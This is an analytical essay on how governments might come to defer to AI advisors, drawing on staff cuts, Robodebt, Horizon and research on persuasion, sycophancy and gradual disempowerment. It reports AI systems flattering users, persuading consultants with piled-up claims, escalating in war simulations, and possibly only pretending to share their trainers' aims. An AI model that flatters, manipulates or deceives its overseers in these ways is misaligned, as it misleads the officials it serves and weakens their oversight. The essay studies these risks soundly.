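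A government can rebuild lost skills if it can hire people who have them. In 2011, after years of outsourcing large computer projects, Britain set up the Government Digital Service and hired its own designers and programmers. It could do this because thousands of designers and programmers worked in the private sector. Strategic competence is harder to rebuild this way because it also depends on knowing things like what a ministry recently promised an ally, and there is no comparable market of people with that knowledge.

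### The American staff cuts

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has cut several of the offices that analyse strategy or check other people's analysis. There is no public evidence that AI caused these cuts.

The NSC had 186 policy staff at the end of Joe Biden's term. On January 22, 2025, the White House told 160 officials on loan from other agencies to clear their desks, and after further dismissals in April and May the NSC had fewer than 50 policy experts, according to Curlee. She attributes the dismissals to a demand for political loyalty. She lost her own job in them, so she has an obvious interest, but the administration's allies gave similar reasons. A Trump official quoted in the Institute for Global Affairs' *After Mike Waltz Exit, Trump Slashes NSC Staff* (2025) said, "We’re gutting the Deep State."

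There are reasonable arguments for a small NSC. Two of Barack Obama's defence secretaries complained that his staff, which peaked at 222, micromanaged the departments. Bowman and Ordoñez (2025) report in *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup* that Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, proposed a policy staff of 60, as under Eisenhower. The speed of the cuts is harder to defend. Curlee writes that agencies couldn't find out whom to call at the White House, and that new appointees went days or weeks without access to vital intelligence because the people who could have arranged it had gone.

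She also blames the cuts for the poor planning of the war with Iran, including the failure to prepare for the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. But by her own account the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned Trump about the strait, so the cuts had not kept that knowledge from him. A large staff does not guarantee good planning either. George W. Bush had roughly 204 policy staff, and Curlee says that postwar planning for Iraq failed partly because nobody reconciled what the departments wanted.

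The office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies has shrunk from about 2,000 people to a little more than half that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). About 20 people have left its National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. Many of those who left the wider office went back to their home agencies, so the government still employs them, but it has lost the place where they had to agree on a text or record why they didn't.

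On March 13, 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to close the Office of Net Assessment, reassign its staff, cancel its contracts, and give him a plan within 30 days for rebuilding it around his priorities. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reports that a Republican senator, Chuck Grassley, had accused the office of financial waste a month earlier. The New York Times (2025) noted that the office often took on high-risk research and that its work sometimes produced no tangible or immediate results, which is roughly what one would expect from an office that looks 30 years ahead. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Net Assessment*, cites an October 2025 Washington Post report that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form. But a July 2026 list of officials from the Department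 of Defense (2026) still puts Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions", so the office may have come back without its director's old rank.

The firmest evidence of lost competence concerns weapons testing rather than strategy. The Pentagon's operational testing office gives a second opinion on whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shed staff, and its civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office also cut the number of programmes it oversaw by about a third, from 265 to 173, but that still left almost four programmes per civilian post, up from three before the cuts.

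GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, some in kinds of warfare they didn't know, and they thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Staff in a shrinking office have reason to stress the danger, and former officials told Defense One in 2025 that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. But GAO agreed that the office had lost oversight capacity. Restoring 15 posts also doesn't bring back the expertise of the people who held them.

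In July 2026 the Pentagon moved 25 years of the testing office's annual reports from a public website to a restricted network. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon feared that adversaries could use AI to piece together the weaknesses of American weapons. Officials with the right credentials can still read the reports, but outside experts can't use them to check the Pentagon's claims.

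AI didn't cause these cuts, but they could make wholesale deference more likely, because a department with fewer analysts has more reason to ask an AI and fewer people to check the answer. In the months before the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the NSC office for Latin America had one senior director and almost no working staff. TIME reports that during that period Trump asked Grok how Venezuelans would react. There is no evidence that he asked Grok because he lacked staff, and the CIA and special forces had been planning the operation for months. But a larger staff would have included someone whose job was to give him another answer.

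### The chancellor trap

A leader with a large, skilled staff can still lose control of what gets decided. Niu calls this the chancellor trap, after the chief ministers of imperial China, and argues that effective authority moves to whoever chooses the papers a ruler sees and drafts the replies, even though the ruler keeps the formal right to decide.

Niu's example of controlling the flow of papers comes from the Tang dynasty. After a great rebellion in the eighth century, emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders because the civil service was too slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to deliver some reports first and hold others back. If news of a famine reached the emperor after he had approved a campaign, it could not affect his decision, although nobody had forged anything.

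Software that finds documents for an AI advisor is in a similar position. A common method converts the user's question and every document into lists of numbers, ranks the documents by how close their numbers are to the question's, and passes only the top few to the advisor. Suppose an official asks about payments to a missile programme. A cable about the ally's police trap may use none of the same language and rank fortieth. The advisor then writes its paper without it, and the official has no sign that the cable exists.

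The Ming dynasty shows how drafting can shift decisions from a ruler to his staff. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister so that he could govern alone, but no one person could answer every petition. Secretaries later began attaching a proposed reply to each one, which the emperor could approve in red ink or replace with his own. The official history records that the emperor approved whatever they proposed. Approving a draft took a stroke of the brush, while rejecting it meant working out the whole matter again, so the draft became the default. An AI's options paper becomes the default in the same way when a minister has ten minutes to decide and no other paper to read.

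The parallel is imperfect because eunuchs and secretaries had careers and factions of their own, and an AI needn't. An emperor who approves every draft may also still be governing, if his secretaries have learned exactly what he wants. Likewise, a minister who signs everything her AI proposes may be governing through it or may have ceded her decisions to it, and an observer can't tell which from her signatures.

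### Fewer failures or hidden ones?

Niu also tests whether capable administrations keep their AI failures out of public view, using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The test relates a United Nations index of the quality of a country's online public services to whether the AI Incident Database, which is based largely on press reports, recorded any AI failure in that country that year. Niu compares each country with itself over time and allows for a steady trend.

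When a country's score rose by 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, the chance of a recorded incident the following year was about 10 percentage points lower, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about 20 points. A stricter test also linked higher scores to a lower chance of an incident, but it could use only six countries because the others had incidents either every year or never. Digital services had no clear link to the number of incidents per head. Niu calls the results suggestive because the study covered so few countries.

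Even a precise result wouldn't show that governments hide failures. Suppose a country has ten failures a year and each has a 10 percent chance of reaching the press. The chance that at least one does is 65 percent. If better administration halves the number of failures, that chance falls to 41 percent. If it instead halves each failure's chance of reaching the press, the chance that at least one does falls to 40 percent. The database would look practically the same in both cases, and Niu accepts that it can't be used to distinguish them.

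Niu finds the more pessimistic explanation plausible because of cases such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing. It ran for years before a royal commission examined it. The case shows that a well-organised state can go a long time without noticing serious harm, but not that this is common, since failures that a state quietly fixes don't lead to royal commissions. To distinguish between the two explanations, auditors would have to check a random sample of decisions, including those nobody had complained about.

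The panel also measures online services and AI incidents in general, not whether ministers took an AI's strategic advice. Strategic failures may be even harder to see than unfair debts, because a welfare recipient who gets a wrong bill knows about it, but nobody is notified when a ministry could have settled a matter with one phone call to a regulator.

### Could AI remember for the ministry?

Governments already lose much of their institutional memory without AI. Officials move on every two years, new governments dismiss their predecessors' advisers, and the one person who remembers the last negotiation may be on leave. With an AI that could search thirty years of cables, a new planner might learn within a minute that the ministry had made the same threat before and had to back down. If the NSC had had a good system like this in January 2025, the newcomers could have found out what their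 departed predecessors had promised to allies.

Such a system can retrieve only written records, and much of what Curlee describes was never written down. A ministry could record more of it, for example by interviewing officials before they leave, but it would also need to protect the quality of its records. If officials let the AI draft both the recommendation and the reasons for it, the archive will slowly fill with the model's explanations. A planner in 2040 who looks up why the ministry froze the bank might find a fluent explanation that had no part in the decision.

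AI could also spread expertise more widely. fp21 considers the hope that one expert diplomat could use it to cover a much larger portfolio, or even replace a whole country desk. It cites a 2024 review of many experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination did well at producing content and badly at making decisions. Those experiments used older models, and the gap between the two kinds of task may have changed since.

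fp21 also quotes Miles Williams, who observes that the people he sees using AI well built up their skills before the tools were readily available. If he is right, the expert who can safely run a whole desk with AI is a product of the old apprenticeship, and a ministry that closes the desk loses the place where it would have trained her successor.

How much a government could lose therefore depends on what it has now. A small state whose foreign ministry has four people for all of Asia never had rival offices or many analysts. It may get its first decent options paper on a distant crisis from an AI, and the four officials will probably understand Asia better from arguing with it. A large ministry with a hundred senior analysts gains less from each paper and has far more to lose if it stops hiring the people who would eventually replace them.

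## Why would the advisor become hard to overrule?

A ministry could overrule its AI advisor less and less even if it keeps hiring and training analysts. Some of that reluctance would be justified, since an official with no special information should defer to an advisor that is right more often than she is. But she would be deferring too much if, for example, she dropped an objection for which she had strong evidence.

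An official can find the advisor hard to overrule because she fears blame, because records leave out successful overrides, or because the rules require her to prove the machine wrong. It also becomes harder when the AI writes the alternatives and argues against her. Loss of skill is different because it makes her a worse judge, so deferring to the advisor becomes more reasonable.

### Why good overrides leave no trace

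Suppose the sanctions official persuades the minister to reject the AI's advice to freeze the bank on Friday. If the bank then moves the missile money, everyone can see that the override failed. If the bank was innocent, the ally doesn't protest and the bank's lawyers don't sue, but nobody can prove that they would have if the minister had frozen it. The AI's mistake never enters its record, because nobody acted on it.

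Suppose the AI advises on 100 decisions and is wrong about ten. Staff override it seven times, rightly in five cases and wrongly in two. Suppose a reviewer can see every failure that happened but none that the overrides prevented. She would find five failures among the 93 decisions where the government followed the AI, and two failures and no visible benefits among the seven overrides. She would conclude that the AI is wrong about 5 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent, and that overriding it only does harm, when it prevented five failures and caused two.

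Careful staff make their AI look better than it is by filtering out its bad advice, and a manager who trusts its record may decide that their checking isn't worth the money. Lenders face a similar difficulty, which statisticians call the selective labels problem, because they can't observe whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

The record isn't always this lopsided. When a government follows bad advice and the plan fails, the failure counts against the AI. If the AI advises waiting and the minister acts and succeeds, people can see the success. Some mistakes also come to light whatever anyone does, as when Stanislav Petrov rejected a missile warning in 1983 and no missiles arrived. The problem is worst when the AI recommends an action and the government declines, because then nobody learns what the action would have done.

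The reported near-boarding of a Chinese cargo ship in 2026 is a rare known case of people rightly overruling an AI, and it became public only through a leak. Nobody seems to have compared an AI's reputation inside a government with its actual accuracy, so the size of the gap between them is unknown.

### Who has to prove what

Asking dissenters for evidence is often sensible, since most objections to a good advisor are wrong, but not when only the institution can get that evidence. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon software show how long faulty systems can stay in use when challengers are asked for evidence they can't get, although neither involved AI or strategy.

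From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used Robodebt, an automated system for recovering overpaid welfare. It spread the income in a person's tax records evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. Murphy (2021), the judge who approved a settlement with the victims, pointed out in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that many welfare recipients don't earn a constant income. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives her A$500 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden that much each fortnight while on benefits.

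The government's letters told people to disprove the claim or pay, as the Law Society Journal describes. That could mean finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, even though the department had the power to demand those documents itself, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department could have checked the claim more easily, but it didn't have to. Murphy found that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

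People did overrule the system in individual debt cases. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a partisan account by a minister whose party had been in opposition, dates the first critical rulings by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to 2016. On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the method was unlawful. The department neither appealed nor stopped averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission's finding that an appeal would have made these cases public. Without one, the successful overrides stayed out of sight, as they would in the sanctions example, though here officials helped keep them hidden.

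Publicity alone didn't stop the scheme either. It had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. Stopping it took a test case in the Federal Court, which Victoria Legal Aid brought for Deanna Amato, a local government employee. The government had sent letters to her old address, then seized her tax refund of about A$1,700 to pay a supposed debt of A$2,754. Carney (2019) recounts that the government conceded every point just before the trial. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the conclusion that inferring a debt had been "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

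By then the scheme had run for more than four years, and Carney's first ruling was two years and eight months old. Several of the 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) are meant to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions.

From 1999, Horizon, the accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, showed false cash shortfalls in local branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to make up the difference, and about 1,000 of them faced prosecution. Also in 1999, Parliament repealed a rule requiring prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly. Courts in England then presumed that it was, unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters could rarely find such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of the system's faults.

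Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry* quotes the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, who found that some senior employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors. He wrote that, for practical purposes, the Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

Subpostmasters made progress by suing together. More than 500 of them sued the Post Office in 2017, and it agreed to pay £58 million, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. In December 2019, twenty years after the rollout, a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Most convictions still stood in January 2024, when more than 10 million people watched a television drama about the case. Parliament then passed a law that has quashed 611 convictions, as The Justice Gap's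 *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports. Public anger probably explains why Parliament cleared so many people at once, since the court had established the error four years before the drama.

In both cases the institution had its own reasons to defend the computer system, so the delays don't show how much people trusted it. Post Office managers may have been protecting the organisation. Murphy thought Australian ministers and senior officials should have seen the flaw, but found little evidence that they knew the system was unlawful.

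A minister is also in a far stronger position than a welfare recipient, because she can reject a recommendation without proving anything. A junior analyst who doubts the AI's memo while the supplier keeps its error rates secret is closer to the recipient's position. In one respect the analyst is worse off than the Australians, who could at least hope to find an old payslip. If she thinks the AI undervalues the ally's goodwill, no document can prove her right, so under a rule that demands proof she will lose even when her judgment is better.

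Some rules do not let people overrule a tool. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a November 2026 warning from Australia's Centre for Public Integrity. The centre said that a tool for setting older people's home-care support often underrates their needs, and that the assessors who use it are not allowed to correct its mistakes. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* reports that the health department calls the tool a set of fixed rules rather than AI. An assessor still interviews each person at home, so she may see that the result is wrong but be unable to change it.

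### Arguing with the author of the options

Suppose the analyst tells the minister that Friday's freeze is a mistake, and the minister asks what to do instead. If the AI wrote the options paper, the other choices may be a freeze on Monday or one with wider exemptions. The quiet approach to the ally's regulator won't be in the paper unless the analyst works it out herself, which could take two days, while the AI can answer her objections in seconds.

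The advisor may also argue better than she does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and could earn large bonuses. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

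Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them question the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only one point, which could be chance. But when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

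The advantage seems to come from making more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

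When a minister asks the AI to respond to her analyst, she may find its rebuttal just as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right. If so, its persuasiveness is no evidence that it is right. The AI's track record is a good reason to side with it, but a fluent page of statistics adds little to that reason.

The experts in this study did the persuading, and their audience was online survey participants, who had less reason than a minister to resist and often knew less. The AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The persuaders were also strangers to their audience, whereas a minister may have trusted her analyst for years. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a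 short-lived effect is enough when the minister signs the decision the same afternoon.

A second study looked at professionals trying to check an AI. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes the study, in which Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues observed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees using GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When consultants questioned its answer, GPT-4 replied with more supporting statistics. If they kept pressing, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion.

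Downes, an education researcher, objects that the study used a 2023 model and that the task may not have had a correct answer. A person who believed in a plan would defend it too. The tactics also don't show how many consultants gave up a better answer, and a chatbot that abandoned its view at the first objection would be useless for checking anyone's reasoning. Still, an official who tests the AI's advice only by arguing with it may end up more confident without having seen any new evidence.

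AI can also make dissent easier. The analyst could ask it for the best case for approaching the regulator and get a decent draft in minutes. When Alex de Waal asked Claude for a memo on attacking Iran, it also suggested alternatives to attacking, though he hadn't requested any. Asking for the opposing case works best when the analyst already suspects that an option is missing, and when the AI she asks doesn't share the advisor's blind spots.

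### When losing skill makes deference right

Suppose the leader stops forming her own views because the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and her accuracy falls from 70 to 55 percent for lack of practice. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is right rise from 3.9:1 to 7.4:1. She needs stronger evidence to justify an override, so she overrides less, gets less practice, and her accuracy may fall further.

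This reluctance is justified each time. If she kept forming views, she would disagree with the AI on 46 questions in 100 instead of 34, but she would be right in only five or six of those disagreements instead of seven. Given that record, colleagues who learned to discount her objections would be right to do so.

The loop reaches its limit at 50 percent, where she is guessing. Her disagreement then carries no information, and the odds that the AI is right are 9 to 1, the same as its overall record. The odds also rise when the AI improves, so a growing reluctance to overrule it isn't proof that anyone has lost skill.

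On ordinary questions, the decline in her accuracy may do no harm. A leader who always sides with the AI is right 90 percent of the time whether her own accuracy is 70 percent or 55. The harm appears when the AI gets worse, perhaps in a crisis unlike anything in its training, where it is right only 60 percent of the time. If her accuracy is still 70 percent, she should trust her own judgment when they disagree, because the odds favour her by about 1.6 to 1. If it has fallen to 55 percent, she should still follow the AI, and she will make ten more mistakes per hundred decisions than she would have made with her old skill. With that skill, she might also have been the person most likely to notice that the AI had become less reliable.

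These numbers are invented, and the evidence for skill loss is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies showed. Nobody seems to have followed the same people to see whether greater reliance weakens their skill and weaker skill then makes them rely on AI even more.

### Rejecting one recommendation and replacing the advisor

A minister could overrule her AI advisor every month and still be unable to do without it. She can easily reject Friday's freeze, and the AI will write next week's paper as usual. To replace the advisor, her government would need evidence about its performance over many decisions, and either another system or enough capable staff to do the work.

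Some caution about replacing an AI advisor is justified. An advisor that is right 90 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of making at least one mistake in twenty major decisions, so a single failure is a poor reason to drop it. Several failures of the same kind are a better reason, but they also cast doubt on earlier decisions. If the ministry concludes that its AI misjudges banks, it will have to reopen every freeze it ordered on the AI's advice. That gives officials a motive to treat each mistake as a one-off, much as the Australian department did when it left its tribunal defeats unappealed and kept averaging incomes.

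Admitting a general fault can lead to large compensation bills and criminal investigations. By the end of January 2026, victims of the Post Office Horizon scandal had received about £1.44 billion in redress, and 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but could miss that date by up to five years without more staff.

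Replacing software doesn't guarantee that an institution will treat its results differently. The Post Office moved to an updated version of Horizon, Horizon Online, in 2010. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that some employees knew the new version had bugs too, and that wrongful convictions continued until 2015. A parliamentary committee has since reported evidence of problems with Capture, the accounting system that came before Horizon. If that evidence holds up, the Post Office wrongly trusted three successive systems over its subpostmasters. A ministry that changed its AI supplier but still made dissenters prove the machine wrong could make the same mistake.

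## Will politics and rivalry speed up deference or stop it?

If governments and parties that follow AI advice seem to do better, others will copy them, and any that return to slower human judgment may fall behind. Deference could then spread even among leaders who dislike it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something like this could happen across the economy, culture and the state together. Like Altman's accidental takeover, their scenario doesn't require an AI that seeks power. They think these systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to listen to them, and it would have less reason if it were funded by taxes on AI profits. As machines become better and cheaper, decision-makers come under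 pressure to cut human involvement. They write that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may struggle to stop the growing deference to AI even if they notice it. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend some of the gains on influencing policy and public opinion, which puts pressure on the politicians who would have to resist. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

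### When a rival stops checking

Much of their argument about competition concerns firms. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to those that give AI more control. A firm that falls behind can go bankrupt, but a state that conducts its foreign policy badly usually survives. Political parties are more like firms, since they can lose office every few years. But a party can win an election using AI to write leaflets and choose which voters to target, and still decide for itself what to do about a foreign bank.

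Suppose two rival governments can each spend two days checking their AI's advice or act on it at once. If both check, each gains 3 units. If both act at once, they make more mistakes and neither gets ahead, so each gains 2. If only one acts at once, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each government therefore does better by skipping the checks, whatever the other does, even though both would gain more if both checked than if neither did.

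This result depends on how much speed is worth. If checking catches enough mistakes to raise the slower government's gain from 1 to 2.5, the trap no longer holds, because a government does better to keep its checks even when its rival skips them. Speed probably matters most when intercepting missiles, answering a cyberattack or freezing money before it moves. It matters much less in keeping an alliance together, where a rival that signs whatever its AI recommends may be helping the government that checks.

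Governments would also struggle to see who was doing better. Suppose one government follows its AI and succeeds in 60 percent of its disputes on average, while another relies on its own staff and succeeds in 50 percent. After twenty disputes each, the second would still have succeeded in at least as many as the first nearly a third of the time. But a finance ministry that hears its rivals use AI may adopt it for fear of falling behind, before it has good evidence that AI helps.

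Expectations can have a similar effect on staffing. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when people expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in learning to do it, which makes the takeover more likely. fp21 quotes a report from Harvard's Belfer Center predicting that AI could cut the workforce of foreign ministries "to a bare minimum" within fifteen to twenty years. A minister who believed that forecast would hire fewer junior diplomats now, and a graduate who believed it would choose another career. Those decisions could help make the forecast come true, even if AI turned out to be mediocre at diplomacy.

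The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress, openly or not. If progress stalled while good officials could still improve on the AI's advice, governments that kept those officials would have an advantage, and competition would favour human judgment. The forecasting contests showed no sign of a stall through the summer of 2026, but they measured skill at prediction, not at choosing aims.

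### A treaty nobody could inspect

States have escaped this kind of trap before by agreeing to joint limits. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that arms control should address military risks including gradual disempowerment, escalation, and AI systems that only pretend to share their trainers' aims. They base their case on the idea that war isn't zero-sum, so even enemies can gain from a deal.

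Such deals depend on inspection. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no comparable test, because researchers can't yet read a model's inner workings well enough to convince one another of what it will do.

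A pledge not to defer to AI advice would be harder still to inspect, since the software is the same whether staff check its memos or only sign them. A foreign inspector would have to read the drafts and the officials' notes, which a government would be very reluctant to show a rival. Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits. For example, two governments could tell each other how their staff review AI advice, but neither could confirm the other's account.

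Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played the leaders of invented nations, with choices ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated early on. Violent actions were rarer than peaceful ones, but most of the models sometimes chose them, at moments that were hard to predict. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the problem. All of these models are now old, and simulated leaders don't face the consequences of a real war. Still, if both sides' advisors leaned towards escalation, two governments that deferred to them to keep up with each other could both end up worse off.

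### Whose control?

A state that defers to AI might win its disputes, and it isn't obvious that it would have lost control of anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles, including the ability to act often enough. A ministry that can respond only once a week to a rival that moves every hour lacks that capacity, which illustrates the competitive case for AI well.

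In the sanctions example, the AI reads the payment records and chooses Friday, and officials issue the freeze. This process may work better than it did when people handled every part. The minister needs to keep the ability to set the goal and change it. For example, she might decide in March that the ally's goodwill now matters more than the missile payments. If April's recommendations change accordingly, she has kept control at the level she cares about most. She has lost that control if she no longer knows what she wants until the options paper arrives, even though no AI has gained a goal of its own.

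Chin and colleagues also treat control as relative, so one group may have it when another has lost it. A country's security services could therefore become more effective against a rival while its elected leaders lost control over the services' purpose. The country would still do better in a contest between states, because its policies affect rivals regardless of how well the cabinet discussed them.

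### What 272 experts feared more

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can revise their own. One of the risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and becoming disempowered or "cognitively enfeebled".

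Competitive dynamics, a race in which developers or states deploy unsafe systems to gain an advantage, tied for the highest severity rating from the experts, at 3.49 out of 5. They gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Loss of agency was not among the five risks they rated most severe, or the five they most often named as a top concern.

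The ratings are weak evidence of whether governments will defer. The harm scale counts things like deaths, financial losses and violated rights, and a cabinet that slowly stopped thinking for itself might cause no harm that it counts by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that raters may find security disasters easier to picture than gradual change. Their definition also groups a minister who delegates decisions about a war with a student who delegates an essay. The panel probably leans towards worry, since some experts volunteered, but its members mostly worried about other things.

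The experts also thought that practical, cost-effective measures by governments and companies would make the race less dangerous. When they assumed such measures, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points, to 7 percent, one of the largest drops in the study. Risks that start high have more room to fall, as Saeri and colleagues note, and the experts were not told which measures to assume. Still, the estimate doesn't fit well with the idea that no one can leave the race.

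### Leaders who ignore advice

One reason to expect politics to stop deference is that people who spend decades trying to win office usually want to make decisions themselves and have long practice at ignoring advisers. Trump reportedly went to war with Iran despite a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. What his national security adviser told him is still under "fierce debate" in Washington, according to the World Peace Foundation. A president can ignore a chatbot more easily than his generals, because a chatbot can't resign in protest or brief the press.

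That independence probably covers only a few subjects. Suppose a president's office settles 500 matters a year and the president has strong views on 30 of them. If she rejects the AI's recommendation on half of those and approves everything else unread, she overrides it 15 times and follows it 97 percent of the time. People who watched the news would think she was stubborn, but her government would be deferring wholesale to the AI on matters such as sanctions listings, fishing quotas and aid to small countries.

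Agencies have reasons to resist deference to AI advisors, because their budgets and their staff's careers depend on leaders needing them. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), published by the American diplomats' professional association, devoted much of its May–June issue to AI. One article is titled "AI Should Assist, Not Replace, U.S. Diplomats". Most of the others, judging by their titles, are about putting AI to use, including one on how diplomats already do. Agencies are probably more likely to protect themselves by adopting AI than by opposing it. An agency that runs the advisor and chooses what goes into it stays involved in decisions, but it has less reason to publicise the advisor's mistakes.

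An agency's resistance also lasts only as long as the leader tolerates it, as the dismissals at the National Security Council showed.

Voters could punish a leader for depending on AI, but only if they knew about it. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* contrasts visible uses, such as Albania's AI minister Diella, with less visible ones, such as an official asking a chatbot to summarise a policy area or an adviser using one to think up proposals. An actress has sued over Diella, saying the government used her likeness without her consent, but people can't challenge a summary they don't know about. Ulf Kristersson and Lee Jae-myung were criticised for using chatbots, but there seems to be no study of whether such disclosures lose a leader votes. If they do, a leader can avoid the penalty by having staff consult the chatbot instead.

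### An advisor that agrees

A leader might also use AI heavily and never defer to it, because it tells her what she already thinks. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) that AI could amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Her earlier book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) found that leaders judging a rival's intentions relied heavily on personal impressions and their own expectations, while intelligence agencies looked mainly at military capabilities. An agreeable AI would reinforce the leader's impressions and could make the agencies' assessments seem unnecessary.

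AI models tend to agree with their users. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng of Stanford and her colleagues, who put requests for personal advice to 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models took the user's side 49 percent more often than people did. One user had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins, and ChatGPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". When more than 2,400 people then talked to flattering or unflattering chatbots, they trusted the flattering ones more, and the flattery left them surer that they were right and less willing to apologise.

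The best evidence on the other side is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann 2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, some moral and some strategic. On average, AI advice moved people away from the option they first leaned toward, although most of the experts surveyed beforehand had expected it to push them further toward that option. The AI did offer more considerations on the user's side, but the information in its answers outweighed this flattery. People who used AI often in daily life moved further from their first leaning than others did. Participants showed no preference for a more flattering AI, and leading models are not becoming more flattering over time.

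These findings are fairly consistent. When Schwardmann made the AI more flattering, it changed people's views less, and Cheng's team found that flattery made people more certain. So an ordinary chatbot probably corrects its users a little on average, and would correct them more if it flattered them less. This weakens the simple version of the confirmation argument, in which a chatbot confirms what any leader who consults it already believes.

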